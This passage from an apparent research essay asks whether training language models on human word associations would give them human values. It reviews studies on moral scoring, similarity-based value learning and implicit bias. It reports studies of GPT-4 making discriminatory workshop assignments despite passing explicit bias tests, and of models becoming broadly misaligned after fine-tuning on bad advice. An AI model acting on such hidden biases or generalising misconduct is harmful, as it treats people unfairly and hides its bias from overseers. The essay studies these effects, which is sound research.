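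Associations had less of an advantage with whole sentences. Ramezani and Xu averaged the scores of the words in Reddit posts, tweets and short rules of conduct, and correlated the averages with people's judgments of whether the text was about morality. The correlations were .48, .28 and .24 for associations, and .52, .27 and .24 for word2vec with the same moral list. GPT-4 did worse than both, at .38, .21 and .19.

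Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, added the missing direction. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each running from vice (−1) to virtue (1). They took 626 cues that a dictionary already classifies in this way and let the scores spread through the association network:

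new scores = α × S × old scores + (1 − α) × starting scores

S contains the strengths of the links, adjusted for how well connected each word is, and α determines how far the scores spread. Repeating the step lets *mother* pass some of its score to *life* through *birth*. The resulting scores correlated at .28 with a larger moral dictionary, compared with .20 for Ramezani and Xu's method.

Xiang and colleagues then did the same with associations from Llama 3.1 8B, and the correlation was .29. By this test, an ordinary language model's associations already contain as much moral information as people's, so training would have little to add. But the test is crude, because the larger dictionary scores words by how they occur in news articles that people marked for moral content. The researchers suspect that this favours a model trained on text. On valence, where the ratings are much better, human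 associations performed better than Llama's.

### What training would pass on

De Deyne and colleagues trained Llama to associate as people do, but didn't test whether this also changed how it evaluates things. The differences between human and model associations give some idea of what training might change. For the 50 most negative cues in each of the five areas of morality, Xiang and colleagues found that 24% to 40% of human responses were concrete, compared with 12% to 33% of Llama's. They also describe the human responses as more emotional (67% to 72%, compared with 54% to 61%). However, they counted a response as emotional if it appeared in a list of over 13,000 rated words, many of which are neutral. The average arousal of the responses is a better measure, and it shows no consistent difference. It was higher for people on sanctity (3.81 against 3.60), higher for Llama on authority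 (4.10 against 3.78), and about the same in the other three areas.

Human associations also group moral words only loosely by kind of value. Zhang and Ma looked for clusters in association networks built around words from Moral Foundations Theory. The human clusters matched the theory's categories better than chance, but only modestly. A model trained on associations might therefore learn that *betrayal* is bad without learning to treat it as a failure of loyalty.

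### Learning values from a few examples

The case for the third step rests on an experiment by Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and asked people how similar each pair was. Other people rated every action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. About 20 people judged each pair, and 20 rated each quality.

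The researchers then extracted similarities between the same actions from 20 language models and gave each model's similarities to a simple learning program. The program saw only how similar the actions were to one another, not the actions themselves. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to the human rating. It learned on half of the actions, then chose among the other half without further feedback.

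Such a program estimates the value of a new action as

predicted value = k · K⁻¹y

where y holds the known ratings, K the similarities among the known actions, and k their similarities to the new one. If the known actions are unrelated to each other, this is just each rating multiplied by its similarity to the new action, then added up. Suppose the program knows that stealing a quarter rates 40 points below neutral and paying for a coffee 30 points above, and it has to judge refusing to pay a taxi driver. With human-like similarities of .8 to stealing and .1 to paying for coffee, the prediction is .8 × (−40) + .1 × 30 = −29. A model that noticed mainly the word *pay* might give similarities of .3 and .7. The prediction would then be +9, and the program would approve of cheating the driver.

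The table shows how strongly a model's agreement with human similarity judgments correlated with the average rating of the actions the program chose.

| Quality | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | .36 | .63 |
| Integrity | .23 | .61 |
| Loyalty | .35 | .60 |
| Social status | .13 | .55 |
| Compassion | .33 | .53 |
| Popularity | .24 | .45 |
| Honesty | .08 | .41 |
| Fairness | .15 | .35 |
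| Enjoyability | .31 | .23 |
| Difficulty | .13 | −.24 |

More human-like similarities were associated with better choices among new actions for every quality except difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues think depends too much on the individual. During the learning phase, however, the more human-like models led to slightly more choices rated below 50 for morality and three other qualities, although the average rating was higher. Most of these choices were only just below 50, and seriously bad ones became rarer.

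The 20 models differ in many ways besides their similarity judgments, so the correlations alone could reflect the models' general quality. In a second, more convincing test, the researchers gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones, and the program's choices improved for every model.

They also tried similarities based on the length of the descriptions. With these, the program made about 438 immoral choices in 1,000 rounds on new actions, compared with 18 when it used human similarities. This is a weak comparison, since the length of a description has nothing to do with morality.

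A more serious problem is that people may rate stealing and refusing to pay as similar partly because both are wrong. The similarities would then already contain the values the program is supposed to learn, just as word associations may share a process with the ratings they predict. Wynn and colleagues also used similarity judgments of whole actions, not word associations, and all their raters were English speakers in the United States. When they let nine chatbots choose the actions directly, most made less than one immoral choice per run on average, which left little variation to explain. The correlation between human-like similarities and average rating was only .10.

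Even if the result holds for associations, human-like concepts make it just as easy to learn to prefer what people condemn as what they approve of, because reversing the sign of every known rating in the formula reverses every prediction. Emergent misalignment may be an example. A model that groups bad financial advice with other things people consider bad could generalise from a few thousand examples of that advice to the whole group.

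### From values to conduct

Wynn and colleagues wrote their program to choose actions with high predicted ratings, so it always acted on what it had learned. A chatbot may not act on the associations it has learned. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that a chatbot's associations and decisions are connected.

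Bai and colleagues began with GPT-4's nearly perfect results on standard tests of prejudice. In one test, it correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions by saying that it had too little information. They then gave it two labels, such as *black* and *white*, and a list of words, and asked it to pick a label for each word. Unlike free association, this is a forced choice. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to *white* and all eight unpleasant ones to *black*. Across eight models trained on human feedback, they found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

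The decisions were subtler. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to assign one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Yet when asked about one person at a time, such as whether a female student should study science, it mostly answered yes.

The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high with each additional point of bias in GPT-4's associations. But the researchers asked for the associations and decisions in a single prompt, so GPT-4 may have been staying consistent with what it had just written. They also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word lists. The result shows that associations and decisions are correlated, but not that changing the associations would change the decisions.

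In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) shifted models' internal vectors along a direction for arousal. This greatly changed how often the models refused requests, though perhaps only because it made words such as *sorry* more or less likely.

Other evidence suggests that good evaluations are easy to override. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested models trained on different mixtures of text about AI, including one with extra material about well-behaved systems. Some misbehaved much less at first, but all became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. If whole documents about good conduct don't protect a model from this, single-word associations probably won't either.

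### Prejudice, disagreement and first reactions

People's word associations reflect their stereotypes as well as their values. Xiang and colleagues found that *immigrant* and *homosexual* had lower moral scores in the human network than in Llama's. Training Llama to associate words as people do could therefore make it more prejudiced, and if associations influence decisions, as Bai and colleagues' results suggest, that prejudice would also affect its decisions.

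Developers could remove offensive responses before training, but someone would have to decide which responses express a prejudice and which a value, and the response counts can't settle that. Removing direct links also leaves indirect ones. If a filter removes *criminal* as a response to the name of an ethnic group, *police* and *prison* may still connect the two. A better reply, made by Bai and colleagues, is that a model needs to know stereotypes to recognise them. They recommend using association tests to find where a model needs closer examination. This favours using associations to test models more than to train them.

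Averaging responses is a problem even when they contain no prejudice. If half of a population answers *abortion* with *murder* and half with *choice*, the average valence of the responses describes nobody's view. The raw counts preserve both answers, and researchers can collect separate norms for different groups, or steer a model towards one culture's associations, as Dai and colleagues did. These methods avoid the averaging problem, but developers still have to choose whose associations a model should have, as they do with preference comparisons.

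Views also change. Ramezani and Xu compared Spanish associations from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among words that gained moral associations, pandemic-related words, such as the word for *protocol*, gained more than unrelated words, such as the word for *rain*. A model trained on the earlier responses would not reflect this change.

A first response is not a considered judgment, but Ramezani and Xu see its immediacy as an advantage, since psychologists have found that feelings such as disgust help turn smoking into a moral issue. Disgust is a poor guide to wrongdoing, however. In Xiang and colleagues' human network, the most negative words included *disgusting*, *vomit* and *dirty*, while Llama's included *betrayal*, *cheating* and *discrimination*. Few people would say on reflection that vomiting is worse than betraying a friend. The ranking depends partly on the theory, which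 treats impurity as a moral matter, but on this evidence Llama's associations are closer to considered moral judgment than people's.

People's associations also don't settle what is right. Association norms collected in 1968 contain the attitudes of 1968, and recording those attitudes perfectly would not make them correct. Supporters of association data can accept this and make the more modest claim that a model has to understand what people care about to take it into account. The model would then use the data to learn about people, not to decide what it should do. This position is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the idea that human-like associations are enough to produce good values.

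### Evidence that would show a change in conduct

To show that an evaluative structure learned from associations affects what a model does, researchers would have to change only the associations, which they could do with an invented word. Suppose that two copies of an open model learn associations to *velming*, a made-up pastime, but no facts about it. One copy learns responses such as *cruel*, *shame* and *awful*, and the other learns *kind*, *pride* and *lovely*. The researchers then ask each copy to plan a day out for a group of children, with velming as one of several options. If the first copy avoids velming and the second recommends it, associations alone have changed a decision. If the copies rate *velming* differently but plan the same day, they have learned an evaluation without acting on it.

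A test with real words would compare a model trained on human associations with a control trained on the same responses shuffled among the cues. Both models should answer questions that call for advice and leave out the cues used in training. If the control gives harmful advice on 20% of the questions and the trained model on 15%, detecting the difference reliably takes about 900 questions per model. Weckauff and colleagues used 350, and found that asking each question only once missed many harmful answers.

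Better advice could still come from something other than evaluation, such as a preference for short, common words. To test this, the researchers should find the direction in the model's vectors that the training changed, reverse that change, and check whether the harmful advice returns. They should also fine-tune both the association-trained model and the control on bad financial advice afterwards. If the association-trained model shows less emergent misalignment than the control, its evaluations have some effect on its behavior. If both become equally misaligned, the training has taught the model what people value but not to act accordingly.
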